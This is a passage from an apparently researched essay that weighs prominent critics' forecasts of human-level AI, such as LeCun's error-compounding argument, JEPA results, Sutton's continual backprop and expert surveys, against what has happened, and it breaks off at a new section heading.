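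Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, also belongs in this group, although he has no successor design. His October 2025 interview was titled *AGI is still a decade away*. Willison notes, in a piece of the same title, that the interview starts with Karpathy's claim that agents good enough to work like an employee or an intern will take about a decade. That milestone is narrower than the title suggests.

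Every improvement in language models brings the finished system closer if a critic's design adds to them, but may do nothing for a design that replaces them. Hawkins, like LeCun and Sutton, is a full critic in the sense that he proposes a replacement. Sutskever is close to them because he says that nobody yet knows how to build the essential part, but he still believes in deep learning and might reuse much of it. Chollet's laboratory is trying to make language models obsolete with a design that would replace the whole method, yet his date probably assumes that the existing method will keep improving. His 2030 forecast therefore has more in common with Hassabis's than with LeCun's.

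## How the critics' predictions and designs have fared

None of the critics' dates for human-level AI has arrived, so nobody can check them directly yet. But the critics also made claims about what language models could not do. Several of those claims can be checked, and most of them were too pessimistic. The critics' own designs have produced real results, but these are small compared with the progress needed to meet the dates.

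### The argument that errors compound

LeCun's most exact claim against language models is a formula that he posted in 2023. A personal notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), preserves the text. "Autoregressive" means that the model writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

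P = (1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give the usual example: with an error rate of 1 percent, 100 tokens come out right about 37 percent of the time. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. A smaller e only postpones the collapse:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
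|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun considered this a permanent limit. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University, he still called it "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but it may not describe real systems. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing can repair an error. When LeCun explained the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he called independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the training data might pull an answer back towards the truth. LeCun said no, because the prompts people could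 write vastly outnumber those that training can cover.

The first assumption is doubtful. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements in which only 5 to 10 percent of tokens, such as those in a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on distant context. Grammar and neighbouring words almost determine the rest. If 9 percent of 1,000 tokens carry a 1 percent risk of error and the others carry none, the answer comes out right 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent if every token carried that risk. The chance of a right answer still decays exponentially with length, but eleven times more slowly. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

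It also isn't always clear whether a token is wrong. In a blog post, the software company Lokad gives the example of asking a model to answer, like an opinionated Frenchman, whether Laplace was a great mathematician. An answer that starts with "No" seems wrong until it continues "absolutely not, he was the greatest of his time!" Lokad accepts that the formula fits a task such as reciting the digits of pi, where only one continuation is right.

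The third assumption matters most. Suppose each token can knock an answer off course with probability e, and each token written while it is off course has a probability r of bringing it back. Over a long text, the chance of being on course at any given point settles at

r / (r + e).

With e at 1 percent and r at 10 percent, that is 91 percent after both 100 and 10,000 tokens. Length stops mattering if r is above zero, though a small r still gives poor results. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the same point without algebra, noting that a model that reasons step by step sometimes reaches a wrong answer and then revises it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

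*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when told that it came from somebody else, but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models mostly had the ability to correct their own errors but needed a prompt to use it.

The hardest test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove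 the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community has verified it. If the models couldn't repair mistakes, they would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of completing a proof that long. It is far more likely that Lean rejected many wrong steps and the models replaced them.

A person made some of the repairs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. LeCun could likewise say that a model with a proof checker and a gifted mathematician is not the system he described. That is a fair defence of his formula, but it makes the formula irrelevant to most of the systems people now use for long tasks, which run programs, read error messages and try again.

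The argument that errors accumulate also applies to LeCun's own design, because a JEPA planner feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next. The planner limits this accumulation by planning again after every action, much as a coding agent runs a program before writing more of it.

The argument was wrong as a forecast that language models would fail at long outputs, but it still describes a model that writes straight through with nothing to check its work. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this weakness the main structural vulnerability of language models and proposes a way to correct faulty segments during generation.

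### LeCun's forecasts of a replacement

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that a new paradigm would emerge within three to five years, after which "nobody in their right mind" would use today's language models, at least as the central component of an AI system, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). The forecast runs until January 2030, so it is still open, and his later statements do not extend that deadline. He repeated his criticism of language models in June 2026, when Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quoted him as calling it an "illusion, or delusion" that scaling would bring them to human-level intelligence.

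Nearly two of the five years have passed, and the strongest general-purpose systems are still built around a language model. Even LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, may not expect that to change soon. Its chief executive, LeBrun, has said that world models complement language models rather than replace them, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*.

People could also disagree in 2030 about what counts as a language model. LeCun excludes systems that search among candidate answers from what he calls pure language models (LeCun and Manyika). By that definition, he could claim success even if the systems in use still relied almost entirely on a token-predicting network. It would be better to judge his prediction wrong if the leading general-purpose systems of January 2030 could not function without that network.

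In March 2024, LeCun told Fridman that over the next few years many systems would be able to plan an answer before giving it, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. The prediction about planning came true within months, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, but he was wrong about the blueprint, since reasoning models still write one token at a time. Developers mainly changed the training, adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

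One technical reason LeCun gave for expecting a different design was that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it cannot spend more on a harder question. Lokad replied that it can write more tokens before answering, which is what reasoning models do. In his interview with Gamble, LeCun now calls this "a very, very inefficient way" of getting a language model to reason. He may be right, but an inefficient method can still reach the goal, especially when companies are willing to pay for the computing.

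### Sutton, Chollet and the ARC tests

Sutton has said that language models are a dead end, but he has given neither a date nor a test, so nobody can check the claim. One of his other technical forecasts, that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, was about nine years too late, because AlphaGo's new combination of deep learning and search broke the trend he had extrapolated. One error about a board game is weak evidence, but his forecast for human-level AI also depends on a sudden improvement in method, and he did not foresee this one a year before it happened.

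Chollet was right that scaling alone would not teach networks to solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. But reasoning models then improved very quickly on the tests he had designed to expose that weakness. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, puts players in small game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The software surrounding the model therefore made a difference of about 30 points.

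This result also bears on Sutton's objection that a language model cannot find out what its actions will lead to. ARC-AGI-3 largely tests this ability, and a model whose weights never changed did this by keeping what it had discovered in its context. Sutton could fairly answer that a short game is very different from a job, in which an agent would have to keep learning for years. Still, anyone who took his objection literally would have expected the scores to stay near zero for much longer than eight months.

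### "Symbols are a special case"

LeCun explains the successes in mathematics and programming by saying that these fields are unusual. He told Gamble that in both, manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning", but he thinks everyday common sense and planning are different. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said that language models are "completely useless" for real-world signals such as video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and no robot does the housework.

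This reply is partly right. AI is much further along in mathematics than in clearing a table, and ARC-AGI-3 does not refute him, because its environments are made of discrete symbols and respond immediately to every move. But he made the exception for symbols late. The 2023 formula does not include it, and compounding errors should have been most damaging in formal proofs, since a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

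LeCun also drew a better distinction when he told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, whereas a person usually has to judge other kinds of output. If progress depends on how easily output can be checked, language models should keep improving quickly wherever a computer can check the answer, and more slowly in work where quality takes months to show. Their successes would then be less surprising but no less important, because much of AI research consists of writing programs and measuring how well they perform.

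The lack of a household robot is weaker evidence against JEPA than it seems, because no other method has produced one either. JEPA's designers have also been working on AI for the physical world for longer than most researchers.

Many other forecasters also expected too little progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for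 his warnings about AI, as saying that, a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Many forecasters guessed too low a number for language models, so LeCun was not unusual in underestimating them. But he was surer than most, giving a mathematical argument that the method had to fail and keeping it on his slides after the reasoning models had appeared.

| Prediction | Made | Falls due | Mark |
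|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: errors compound until long outputs fail | 2023 | No date given | Wrong for systems that can check their work |
| LeCun: systems that plan their answers will appear | March 2024 | "The next few years" | Right |
| LeCun: those systems will not resemble autoregressive models | March 2024 | "The next few years" | Wrong so far |
| LeCun: nobody sensible will use language models as the central component | January 2025 | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open, and looking unlikely |
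| Sutton: a computer becomes world champion at Go in 2025 | Probably 2015 | 2025 | Wrong, about nine years too late |
| Chollet: scaling alone will not solve new kinds of puzzles | Before 2024 | No date given | Right, but developers found another way |

LeCun's record in his own research is better. For years before self-supervised learning became the basis of language models, he promoted the method, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data. He told Manyika that he had not expected its main success to be in language, and he has spent the years since trying to make it work for video.

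### What JEPA can do

The best-documented result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025 while LeCun still worked there. Its abstract, reprinted on Language Log, describes two stages of training. In the first, the network learned from over a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. In the second, it learned to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene, using less than 62 hours of robot video. The researchers then installed it on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. Given a picture of the goal, it planned movements that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, without any reward or training for that task.

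That is the planning cycle from LeCun's 2022 paper working on real hardware, with only 62 hours of robot data. The abstract also reports that V-JEPA 2 named the right motion in 77.3 percent of clips on one video benchmark. On another, a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 percent with five guesses allowed. That was the best result at the time, which shows how hard the problem is. To answer questions about a video, the researchers connected the system to a language model with eight billion weights, and the combination scored 84 percent on a test of perception. This pairing fits LeBrun's word "complementary" better than the idea of a replacement.

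The first stage also weakens LeCun's comparison with children. A million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. A child can do far more after seeing much less, so watching a lot of video is evidently not enough, and a better way of learning from it is still missing. The robots also relied on people to break longer tasks into subgoals, which LeCun's "configurator" is supposed to do. According to Meta's announcement, the researchers supplied a series of pictures as intermediate goals for these tasks, and the arms then succeeded at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 percent of the time.

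Other JEPA systems support the same conclusion. PPC Land lists several from LeCun's 2025 slides, including a video model whose prediction error jumps when an object breaks the laws of physics and an image model that needed about a fifth as many training steps as its rivals. Tech Times reported that researchers close to LeCun posted two preprints in late May 2026. One gives a formal proof about what a JEPA can learn, and the other presents a benchmark on which current world models were brittle. The proof is useful for theory, but its guarantees depend heavily on how the network is trained. The benchmark is more useful for judging the critics' dates because it tests existing systems.

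A competitor is making progress with the approach LeCun rejects. He has said that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail". In September 2026, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs introduced a generative world model that produces up to a minute of video from still images while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as autoregressive and reports that it keeps improving with more computing power. This does not prove LeCun wrong, because generating realistic video of a room is different from planning actions in it. But if human-level AI does require world models, the ones that succeed may not be JEPAs.

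### Continual backpropagation

Sutton's side has one result of comparable importance. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart, and kept its weights from one task to the next. With ordinary training, the network did worse on later tasks, although practice should have made it better, or at least no worse. In the preprint, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

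The cause is that the network's units lose their initial variety. Many stop responding or end up duplicating others, which leaves gradient descent with fewer distinct units to adjust. Continual backprop is meant to prevent this. It keeps a running measure of how useful each unit is, and at every step it replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful ones with new units that have random incoming weights. With this change, the network kept learning new tasks as well as before.

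The experiment is clean and shows a real defect in the standard method that few people had noticed. But it tested whether a network can still learn the next task, which is a separate problem from whether it remembers earlier ones. Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable" rests mainly on giving each weight its own step size, which this study did not test. The study also used small pictures and networks that were tiny compared with a language model. The result belongs to the second of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps.

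### AMI Labs and Oak Lab

Neither company has a product. Oak Lab is five months old and does not seem to have published any results. AMI Labs had about a dozen staff in June 2026, according to Tech Times. In September its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. AMI Labs has released theory papers but no working model for others to try. It has partnered with LeBrun's former company, Nabla, to build AI for healthcare. LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI Labs would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

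FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has put numbers on what comes next:

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AMI Labs' first public product, model or software interface | Median March 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to June 2030 |
| A world model beats leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028 | 21% |
| AMI Labs' valuation at the end of 2027 | Median $5.5 billion |

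The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which LeCun does not, and says that this may be why AMI Labs came last among the new laboratories in the comparison. Even so, the 21 percent looks generous. To count, AMI Labs itself has to release a system, compare it with leading language models and win. FutureSearch puts only about 40 percent of the probability for a first release in 2027. If a win requires such a release, then

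0.21 / 0.40 ≈ 0.53,

so the forecast implies that AMI Labs would beat the language models more often than not, in the same year in which it first released anything. That is possible only because the contest could be one in which language models are weak, such as predicting what a robot's hand will feel. A win of that kind would be good news for the company and would say little about when a machine will match people at everything.

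### What weight this gives the dates

A critic's errors about language models cast the most doubt on the earliest date the critic allows for human-level AI. When LeCun rules it out before April 2031, he assumes both that his own design, JEPA, won't be ready and that language models can't get there first. He knows more than almost anyone about JEPA, but he has underestimated language models more than once, so his earliest date is a much better guide to JEPA than to AI as a whole. The same reasoning applies to Sutton's low figure for 2030, though his record on language models is too limited to count for much either way.

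The six predictions in the table are closer to two or three separate tests, because LeCun's four all follow from one belief, that a system has to search over abstract states to reason. If that belief is false, the four tend to fail together. The record justifies some distrust of confident claims about what language models cannot do, but it doesn't show that LeCun is wrong about robots.

The results from the successor designs give the dates only a little support, because programmes that later fail often produce promising demonstrations too. Suppose a reader gives a design a 10 percent chance of reaching human level by 2040, and that 90 percent of the designs that will succeed have results like these by now, as do 60 percent of those that will not. The results then raise the odds by a factor of 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6, and the chance from 10 to about 14 percent. These inputs are invented, but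 the results could raise the chance much further only if failing programmes rarely produced demonstrations such as a robot moving a cup.

Chollet's date deserves somewhat more weight than LeCun's or Sutton's because of his record, though it is also the vaguest of the three. He stated in advance what would count against him, built the tests, and moved his forecast earlier when systems began to pass them. Evidence that could change LeCun's or Sutton's date in the same way should start to appear between 2027 and 2030. It could come from an AMI Labs model that outsiders can test, an Oak Lab network that learns for months without forgetting, or a robot that works out its own subgoals.

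## Why critics of language models often give near dates

LeCun and Sutton, the two best-known critics, do not expect human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers do. LeCun's dates are about average for the field. Sutton thinks human-level AI is somewhat more likely by 2040 than the field does, but not by 2030. Chollet, Sutskever and Hawkins do seem to expect it sooner than most, probably because the people who start laboratories to look for a way to build it are the ones who think they are close to finding one.

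### The dates side by side

Where someone changed a date, the table gives both versions.

| Person | Design | Milestone | Date | Probability or condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | JEPA | New paradigm | 2028–2030, later 2030–2035 | None given | Jan and Nov 2025 |
| LeCun | JEPA | Human-level AI | Nov 2029 to Nov 2034 | If everything goes well | 2024 |
| LeCun | JEPA | Human-level AI | By July 2035 | "Possibly", but "probably more" | 2025 |
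| LeCun | JEPA | Human-level AI | Not before Dec 2028, then Mar 2034, then Apr 2031 | Lower limits | 2023, 2024, 2026 |
| LeCun | JEPA | Superintelligence | Mid-2040s | "Possibly not" by then, if he meant his lifetime | 2026 |
| Sutton | OaK | Human-level AI, or understanding intelligence | 2030 and 2040 | 25% and 50% | 2015 to 2025 |
| Sutton | OaK | Understanding intelligence deeply | 2030 and 2040 | 10% and 50% | July 2026 |
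| Sutton and Javed | OaK | Much better continual learning | About 2028 | A hope | 2026 |
| Javed | OaK | A trillion weights on 20 watts | 2031–2036 | With the right algorithms | 2026 |
| Chollet | Program synthesis | AGI | Mid-2030s, later about 2030 | Median or earliest date, unclear which | 2025 and 2026 |
| Sutskever | Unpublished | Learning as well as a person | 2030–2045 | None given | 2025 |
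| Hawkins | Thousand Brains | Human-like machine intelligence | About 2039 | Known at second hand | 2019 |
| Hawkins | Thousand Brains | A machine that thinks like a person | "A few years" | "Optimistically" | Undated |
| Carmack and Sutton | Learning from experience | Prototype | 2030 | A goal | 2023 |
| Marcus | Neural networks plus symbols | AGI | Not before 2030 | Offered a bet | 2022 |
| Hassabis | Language models plus one or two innovations | AGI | End of the decade | 50% | Jan 2026 |
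| Hassabis | The same | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given | Oct 2026 |
| Karpathy | None | Agents that work like an employee | About 2035 | None given | 2025 |

A date counts as near here if the speaker's median falls before 2040. Hassabis is the only person here who has stated a median before 2040. Sutskever's range suggests a median in the mid-to-late 2030s, Hawkins's 2039 just qualifies, and Chollet's 2030 qualifies if he meant it as a median. Sutton's 2040 misses by a year, and LeCun's median is probably in the 2040s. Counting Chollet, four of the six people whose medians can be estimated gave near dates, or five if the limit moves to the end of 2040. Marcus, Carmack and Karpathy have said too little about human-level AI for an estimate.

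The usual impression is only partly right. Nobody in the table has ruled out human-level AI in the 2030s, but only Hassabis and Sutton have said when they think its probability reaches 50%.

### What other researchers and the companies expect

In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. The formula for the yearly chance turns this into

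h = 1 − (0.50/0.90)^(1/20) ≈ 0.029.

Some of the 10 percent belonged to years that have now passed. Removing it gives figures that can stand next to the critics' own:

| By the end of | Surveyed researchers | Sutton, July 2026 | LeCun, estimated from his statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 10% | Almost none |
| 2034 | 21% | 29% | 10–25% |
| 2040 | 33% | 50% | No estimate |

By this comparison, LeCun's timeline is typical of AI researchers, though his opinion of language models is unusual. Sutton is more optimistic than the field about reaching human-level AI in the 2030s, but the survey's very demanding milestone may explain part of the difference.

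The survey's median is not a stable basis for comparison, since it was 2060 a year earlier. It also depends on how the question is worded. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that people asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability produced a combined forecast of 29 years, while people asked for probabilities at fixed years produced one of 46. Interviewers nearly always ask critics "how many years?", which is closer to the wording that produces earlier dates. Sutton gives probabilities for fixed years, so the wording can't explain his near dates.

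A more recent panel gives later dates for an easier milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 is 20 percent and the median year is about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.50/0.80).

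Most researchers also share the critics' doubts about method. In a survey for AAAI (2025), the main American association of AI researchers, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Van der Weij noted on LessWrong that 67 percent of the 475 respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, but the results suggest that the typical critic is an academic who is never named in headlines about AGI. If these academics resemble the researchers in the larger survey, the typical critic's date is in the late 2040s or later.

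The late dates could still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier survey round, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. But short timelines are not a sign of better judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.

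Company leaders give the earliest dates. Hassabis changed his several times in 2026. The Paper (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* ("From 'three to five years' to 'two to three years'"), reports that he thought AGI very likely within five years in April, said three to five years (give or take one) in June, and said two to three years in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, adds that other outlets cite different figures for early 2026, so the exact path is disputed. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and Altman has said that AI is already starting to pass AGI on the way to superintelligence, as Kahn reported.

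In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to announcing that AGI had arrived. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he said it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". One headline left out his hedge (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Even Sutskever sounds cautious by comparison, although Brockman's statement can't be assigned a calendar year.

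### Brains as machines, and cheaper computers

Critics may give near dates because they think brains are machines and that computers keep getting cheaper. They reason that if nature produced an intelligent machine, people can build one too, and that the hardware will eventually be good enough. This would explain why critics who call language models a dead end still expect human-level AI eventually. It would also explain why their dates fall near the time they expect computers to match the brain, as is apparently the case with Sutton's 2030 and 2040.

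Cheaper computing can't explain why a critic would expect human-level AI sooner than other researchers, most of whom presumably also accept that computing is getting cheaper. It also fits badly with the critics' main complaint. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress by "grind", which takes money and hard work, from progress by insight, which takes a new idea. They argue that a forecast based on computing power is valid only if no new insights are needed. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever all say that new insights are missing, so they can't infer much from cheaper computers about how long they will have to wait.

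Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing is hard to predict. Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of November 2026 came about nine years before forecasters expected one, according to Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes. If human-level AI requires an idea we don't yet have, a critic's date could be decades too early, or it could be too late.

### Who starts a laboratory

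Suppose 100 researchers each have a design that will in fact take 30 years to work. Sixty of them correctly guess 30 years, 20 guess 50 and 20 guess 10. If only the 20 who guess 10 start laboratories, every founder will give reporters an honest but wrong estimate of ten years. Reporters would have to interview the other 80 researchers to learn that most of the group expect it to take longer.

There is decent evidence that people working on AGI expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* collects 65 public predictions of human-level AI. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 members, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*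 shows that the most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least 60. Both groups included people who expected human-level AI soon, but hardly anyone who expected it very late was working on AGI.

Optimists may be more likely to work on AGI and also more likely to speak publicly about it. In the same dataset, AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, which suggests that some of the effect comes from who speaks up. But for AGI researchers, the differences in the two direct comparisons were small. Surveys gave dates seven years later in one and two years earlier in the other. In one set of interviews, where the interviewer approached both groups, AGI researchers gave a median of 2031 and other AI researchers gave 2062. So the near dates seem to come more from who chooses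 to work on AGI than from who chooses to speak publicly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, similarly suggests in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the language-model companies developing them. Forecasters show the effect too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 28 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and expected it much earlier than other superforecasters did. An open survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* drew respondents whose median date was 2030.

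Sutton fits this account well. He gave his 25 and 50 percent estimates in about 2015, eight years before he joined a start-up and eleven years before he founded one, so his involvement in those companies can't have caused the forecast.

### What a near date is worth to a founder

A less charitable explanation is that founders give near dates because investors and recruits respond to them. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". Sutton seems to accept this explanation, at least for other people's dates. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that some people have reasons to exaggerate AI's importance and above all its speed, according to Ifeng Tech (2026), in *图灵奖得主重磅发言* ("Turing Award winner's big speech").

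If this were the main cause, critics' dates should move closer when they start raising money, but Sutton lowered his probability for 2030 while he was raising it. On the morning of July 19, Jin reported, he gave 10 percent for 2030, after years of saying 25. That afternoon he told journalists, in an interview that Jin published, that he was raising money for Oak Lab and that it was going quite well. His earlier numbers had not changed when he joined Keen Technologies either. Sutton's lower 2030 figure is a rare exception, since Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that it is far easier to find people whose timelines have shortened than people whose timelines have lengthened.

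LeCun's record supports the same conclusion. In 2024 he warned that his best case was "almost certainly not going to happen". He still worked for Meta then and had no investors of his own, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But in April 2026, as chairman of AMI Labs, he ruled out human-level AI within five years even "at the very best". Chollet reportedly gave his own approach a 10 to 15 percent chance of success, which is too low a figure to be useful as marketing.

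A defender of the incentive account could reply that a critic's investors are funding a method. LeCun gains nothing by promising human-level AI in 2031, and he may gain from telling people that his rivals won't have it by then. This is a reasonable point, and it means the account should be tested against dates for the new methods. LeCun's date for a new paradigm had moved later by the month he announced he was leaving Meta, which again is the opposite of what the incentive account predicts. Oak Lab's hope for 2028 has no earlier version to compare it with.

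Incentives could still affect which forecasts get attention, even if nobody changes their forecast in response. If investors prefer founders who sincerely expect quick results, those founders get the money and the interviews, and the rest stay at their universities. Following one founder's statements over time wouldn't reveal this effect.

### Obstacles nobody has met yet

People who plan a project tend to leave out problems they haven't run into. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that managers estimate projects fairly well when they aren't directly involved in them. A critic forecasting the success of their own design is directly involved, and also has to guess when an insight will come.

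If this explanation is right, dates should slip as the work goes on. LeCun has pushed back both his date for a new paradigm and his five-year lower limit for human-level AI. Sutton has kept his date of 2040 for more than a decade, but his programme has only just reached the stage at which a delay would show.

LeCun already corrects for this bias. He said "probably more" than ten years because AI is "almost always harder than we think". Adding ten years to his date because researchers forget obstacles would therefore be double counting. Sutskever and Chollet have not described any such correction, so their dates need a larger allowance for forgotten obstacles.

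### Twenty years away since the 1950s

People have predicted human-level AI within one or two decades since the field began. Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. They reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation they discuss is that a date about 20 years away lets researchers claim their work matters without risk of being proved wrong during their careers.

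They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it could save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found practically no correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI.

The study's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" actually recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then recounted the predictions by occupation:

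| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The tendency to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years still appears after the correction, but mainly among people who work on AGI or write about the future. Other researchers have often given later dates. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled an audience in 1972, most expected human-level AI to take at least 50 years.

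The similarity between failed and current predictions is also weaker evidence against current ones than it seems. A prediction can only have failed by now if its date was fairly close, so failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that finding failed and current predictions alike would therefore suggest that older predictions as a whole differed from current ones. But AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found them fairly similar, which does count somewhat against today's predictions.

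A forecast date should stay the same until new evidence comes in, so the wait should shrink each year. A wait that stays the same length suggests habit. Sutton's median was about 25 years away in 2015 and is 14 years away now, so his date has barely changed. Chollet's wait halved when reasoning models appeared. LeCun's "not in the next five years" looks more like a habit, since he said it in 2023 and again in 2026.

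Sutton may still have based his 2040 date partly on convention. In the interview with Jin, he called it the industry's median estimate and said the real date could be 10 years earlier or 20 years later. If he adopted an existing figure, his forecast and the industry's are not independent evidence. But he was already using the date by 2015, so the industry could have taken it from him.

### Critics with no design to sell

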